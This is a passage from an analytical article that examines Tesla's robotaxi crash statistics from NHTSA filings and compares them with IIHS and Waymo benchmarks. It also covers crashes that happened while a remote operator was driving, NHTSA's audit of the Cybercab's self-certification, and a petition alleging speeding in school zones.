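Tesla may have learned about the injury late, as it perhaps did with the SUV crash of July 2025. But it probably knew before it published, because Motorhead was using NHTSA's November release, which would normally cover reports filed by mid-October. Tesla may instead have defined an injury more narrowly than NHTSA does. If so, the comparison favors Tesla unless the human figure of nine uses the same definition.

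One injury crash would weaken the result but not overturn it. With nine injury crashes expected, the chance of one or none is about 0.1%. National figures suggest only four, which raises the chance to about 9%, too high for the result to be strong evidence. So the case that the cars injure people less often than human drivers do is good, but it depends on a benchmark that outsiders should be able to inspect.

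### Twenty-four crashes without a monitor

Tesla's measures cover only the more serious crashes, while its filings with NHTSA also cover minor ones. Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 through September 2026. A monitor was on board in 19 and absent in the other 24.

Motorhead's counts agree with earlier public figures. NHTSA's May release listed 17 crashes through March, all with a monitor, so Motorhead's 19 implies two more after that. Both list the same two injuries in monitored cars, one of which led to hospital treatment. The post that Basenor relayed reported two crashes from mid-June to mid-July, close to Motorhead's three a month. These checks don't cover August and September, which matter most for Motorhead's argument, and September's total could still rise if Tesla filed some reports late.

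Motorhead uses a figure of nearly 2 million miles driven without a monitor through September, which matches Tesla's announced total. With 24 crashes, that is one every 83,000 miles. This rate is 2.7 times Tesla's figure for minor collisions by human drivers, with a 95% range from 1.8 to 4.1. It is 2.0 times the rough version of that figure for city streets.

Both ratios are lower than the February figure of four times the human rate, but the improvement may not be real. The ranges overlap, and the February figure was probably calculated using paid miles only, while the newer total may include miles without a passenger. The objections to the February comparison also apply here, mainly that some of the reported contacts may be too slight to be included in the human rate.

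#### Did crashes rise faster than miles?

Crashes per mile don't support Motorhead's main claim that robotaxi crashes grew faster than mileage. Monthly crashes rose from three in July to nine in August, then fell to six in September, but Tesla's mileage was also growing very quickly. The table uses Tesla's announced mileage totals and assumes steady growth between them to separate July from August.

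| Period in 2026 | Miles without a monitor | Crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 22 to June 30 | 250,000 | 6 | 42,000 |
| July | 215,000 | 3 | 72,000 |
| August | 470,000 | 9 | 52,000 |
| September | 1.07 million | 6 | 178,000 |

August was somewhat worse than July, though three and nine crashes are too few to show a trend. September was much better than either. If the crash rate had stayed the same all year, the chance of so few of the 24 crashes happening in September would be under 1%. Late reports could raise the September count, but it would take 14 or 15 more crashes to make that month as bad as August.

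On these figures, the cars crashed less often per mile as the fleet grew. Motorhead's claim could be true only if Tesla's mileage totals were badly wrong, and Motorhead itself accepts the total of nearly 2 million. Better software may explain the improvement, or Tesla may have added miles in easier places. New services in Florida and a larger fleet in Dallas changed both where the cars drove and how far.

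Motorhead makes a similar argument about customers' cars. In the first nine months of 2026, crashes in which an air bag opened while Tesla's driver assistance was in use rose 186% from a year earlier on city streets, to 414, and 160% on highways, to 536. These counts also need to be divided by miles driven, and the share of FSD miles that customers drove off the highway had grown from 36% to 42%. Because the cars had a driver at the wheel, the counts provide little evidence about the robotaxis.

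### Five crashes with a remote operator driving

Motorhead counts five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since January 22. In four of the five, according to the crash narratives, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took over. The fifth narrative gives no reason why the car needed an operator.

The two crashes that became public in May followed the same pattern. Remote operators were driving in two of the first 17 crashes and in five of all 43, about 12% both times, though they surely drive a far smaller share of the miles. These crashes have increased as Tesla's unsupervised fleet has grown greatly since the spring.

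In two of the five reports, Tesla did not enter a remote operator in the field for who was driving, and only the narrative mentions one. Tesla listed its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. A researcher who sorted the crashes by their data fields would blame the software for some that a person caused.

Motorhead contrasts this with more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021, none of which describes a remote operator driving at the time. The difference comes mostly from how the companies work, since Waymo's remote staff only advise the car. Bad advice could still contribute to a crash that its report attributes to the software.

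Motorhead also asks whether a car that needs remote drivers is really Level 4. The industry standard requires a Level 4 system to reach a safe stop by itself if it can't go on, and it distinguishes remote driving from remote advice. A robotaxi that stops safely and then waits for a person to drive it out can meet that standard, and Motorhead concedes that the five crashes don't disqualify Tesla. But the crashes show that Tesla's cars get stuck in places where the company has someone drive them remotely, and that this sometimes ends in a crash.

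### How researchers measured Waymo

Waymo's record gives an idea of what better evidence would look like. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American auto insurers fund, studied the crashes that self-driving companies reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how it made those reports comparable with human driving.

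They first removed hundreds of duplicate records. They then excluded incidents in which the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road, or no crash had occurred. These exclusions removed about a quarter of the reported crashes and left 736.

The next test was whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. A crash passed if an air bag opened, because the impact must have been fairly hard and replacing an air bag is expensive. It didn't pass if someone complained of pain but left the scene. Only 159 of the 736 crashes (22%) passed. Of these, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, and in 64 of the 89 the car had no human driver.

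Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same places and years had about four. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

IIHS could do this only for Waymo, because no other company discloses how far its cars drive without a person. It found the federal system inadequate for tracking a large expansion, which fairly describes Tesla's position in the autumn of 2026.

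#### Matching by place and by type of crash

Crash rates differ a lot between cities, so a national average is a poor benchmark for a fleet that operates in only a few of them. To account for this, a researcher can multiply the miles the fleet drove in each city by the human crash rate there, add up the results, and compare the total with the fleet's actual crashes. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles in a city where human drivers have two air bag crashes per million miles, and 1 million miles in a city where they have one. Human drivers would be expected to have 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 air bag crashes over the same miles.

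Even so, the results can vary widely between cities. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, though Waymo had only just started there and IIHS warns that the sample was small.

Matching crashes by type addresses the problem that made the February comparison so unreliable: robotaxi companies report minor scrapes that human drivers don't. IIHS solved this by filtering out the scrapes. Waymo avoids much of the problem by comparing crashes that leave clear records for both groups, such as those in which an air bag opens. It also counts crashes regardless of fault for both groups, so the comparison doesn't depend on who was to blame.

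Waymo's latest analysis covers 271 million miles through June 2026. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer in which an air bag opened. That is about three serious crashes instead of 58, and about 78 air bag crashes instead of 435. In June, Waymo (2026) had published nearly the same percentages from 220 million miles, along with an 82% reduction in crashes with any injury.

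Waymo's study of its own cars deserves some suspicion, but IIHS used a different method and got almost the same result for injury crashes. Both analyses rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports, so the IIHS result is more an independent check on the calculation than on the data.

#### The same tests on Tesla's cars

By IIHS's figures, human drivers have about four police-reportable crashes per million miles, or roughly eight over the 2 million miles that Tesla's unsupervised cars drove through September. The cars had 24 reported crashes of every size. On this rough comparison, they did better than human drivers only if fewer than eight of those crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to call the police.

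If IIHS's share of 22% applied, about five of the 24 would be. But the share should be higher under the current rules, because companies had to report more trivial damage in 2021 to 2024. To get the actual number, someone would have to read all 24 narratives and sort them as IIHS did. That would take perhaps a day and would be more useful than dividing all crashes by all miles again.

Tesla's record of no air bag crashes in 3.1 million miles is consistent with a fleet as safe as Waymo's. Such a fleet would average less than one over that distance, with about an even chance of none. The record also doesn't rule out a fleet only modestly safer than human drivers. At half the human rate, the chance of none would still be 14%.

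More miles will make the crash record more informative fairly soon. If human drivers have one serious-injury crash every 4.7 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without one before the chance that it was just lucky fell below 5%. For deaths, it would need to drive about 250 million miles without one.

Tesla announced on December 2 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total might include rides with monitors, or even testing from before the launch. It could also refer to the unsupervised cars alone, which would have reached about 9 million miles by then at the growth rate of the summer and early autumn. The figure can't be used to calculate a crash rate until Tesla says which miles it includes and NHTSA publishes the crashes for October and November.

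### The audit of the Cybercab

NHTSA's two open files on the robotaxis concern matters that a crash rate would miss. The first is about whether the Cybercab is legal.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA does not approve new models before they go on sale, but it can check them afterwards. Several of the standards were written for cars with a driver, pedals and mirrors. A company whose car lacks such parts can ask NHTSA for an exemption, or it can conclude that the standard doesn't apply and certify the car without one.

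Tesla certified up to 1,000 Cybercabs itself. Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi also has no steering wheel, instead petitioned NHTSA and got its approval in July (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

On September 3, the day of the launch, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification of the Cybercab. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla had certified the cars as meeting all "applicable" standards. The audit covers the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far it depended on Tesla deciding that some standards were inapplicable. Because the certification covers only the standards Tesla considered applicable, its significance depends on which ones Tesla excluded and why.

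NHTSA followed up within two weeks with a Special Order, a formal demand that Tesla answer questions under oath. According to Lambert's *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026), $139 million was at stake. The first deadline was September 30 (dpa-AFX, *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification*, 2026). By late October, it had moved to October 30 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers*, 2026).

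Tesla answered all 21 questions and maintains that the Cybercab complies. But *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) found on November 6 that the public version of its answers contains no information at all. Tesla has a reasonable claim to keep test results and design details secret. Its case for keeping secret its reasons for setting a federal standard aside seems weaker, because those are legal arguments about a public rule, and other companies building cars without pedals will face the same question.

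The audit had produced no findings when Rivers wrote, and it has not slowed Tesla down. The company had 45 Cybercabs on the Texas register when the audit began and 1,224 three months later, more than the 1,000 NHTSA had estimated for the whole audit. Tesla plans to start Cybercab rides in Miami on December 10 and, according to EconoTimes, to deliver the first cars to customers by the end of the year.

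Each new Cybercab raises the cost to Tesla of an NHTSA finding against it. Tesla can fix most of its recalled cars by sending them new software, but it can't add a brake pedal or mirrors that way. If NHTSA decided that the Cybercab needed them, Tesla would have to rebuild the cars, obtain an exemption, or take them off the road. A finding in Tesla's favor would show other manufacturers that they can skip the petition that Zoox filed.

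### Speeding in school zones

On September 23, NHTSA received a petition from a member of the public alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened a second file, DP26010, on October 9 to decide whether to investigate.

The evidence so far is thin. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes or injuries. Three of the incidents are social media videos, which it links to, and the fourth is a complaint to the agency. That complaint is probably the petition itself, so four may be an overcount.

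But the allegation is plausible. Riders filmed robotaxis speeding in the first week of the service in 2025, and the defense that Kornhauser, the Princeton professor, offered then doesn't apply on a street where children are crossing. School zones are also awkward for software because the lower limit applies only at certain hours or while a light is flashing, so a car has to read the sign and work out whether the limit is in force.

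A clean crash record wouldn't show that the robotaxis drive safely, because a fleet could pass schools at 30 mph thousands of times before a child ran out in front of a car. Waymo has had a comparable problem despite its much stronger crash record. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board both opened investigations after Waymo's cars failed to slow or stop properly for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

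NHTSA estimated that the petition covers 1,000 robotaxis. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, called this the first federal number for the size of Tesla's fleet and suspected that it came from the Texas register. But the register listed only 476 cars on September 22 and 811 on October 21, so it can't fully explain the estimate. NHTSA had also used the figure of 1,000 in September for the Cybercab alone, when Texas had 45 of them. The number looks like a round guess, and neither side in the argument over the fleet's size should rely on it.

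Tesla did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the petition. Lambert counts the file as the third federal action against the driverless fleet in about five weeks, after the audit and the Special Order, though those two concern the same certification. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving a petition to grant or deny it, so the deadline is about January 21, 2027. If NHTSA grants the petition, it will open a formal defect investigation, which could lead to a recall.
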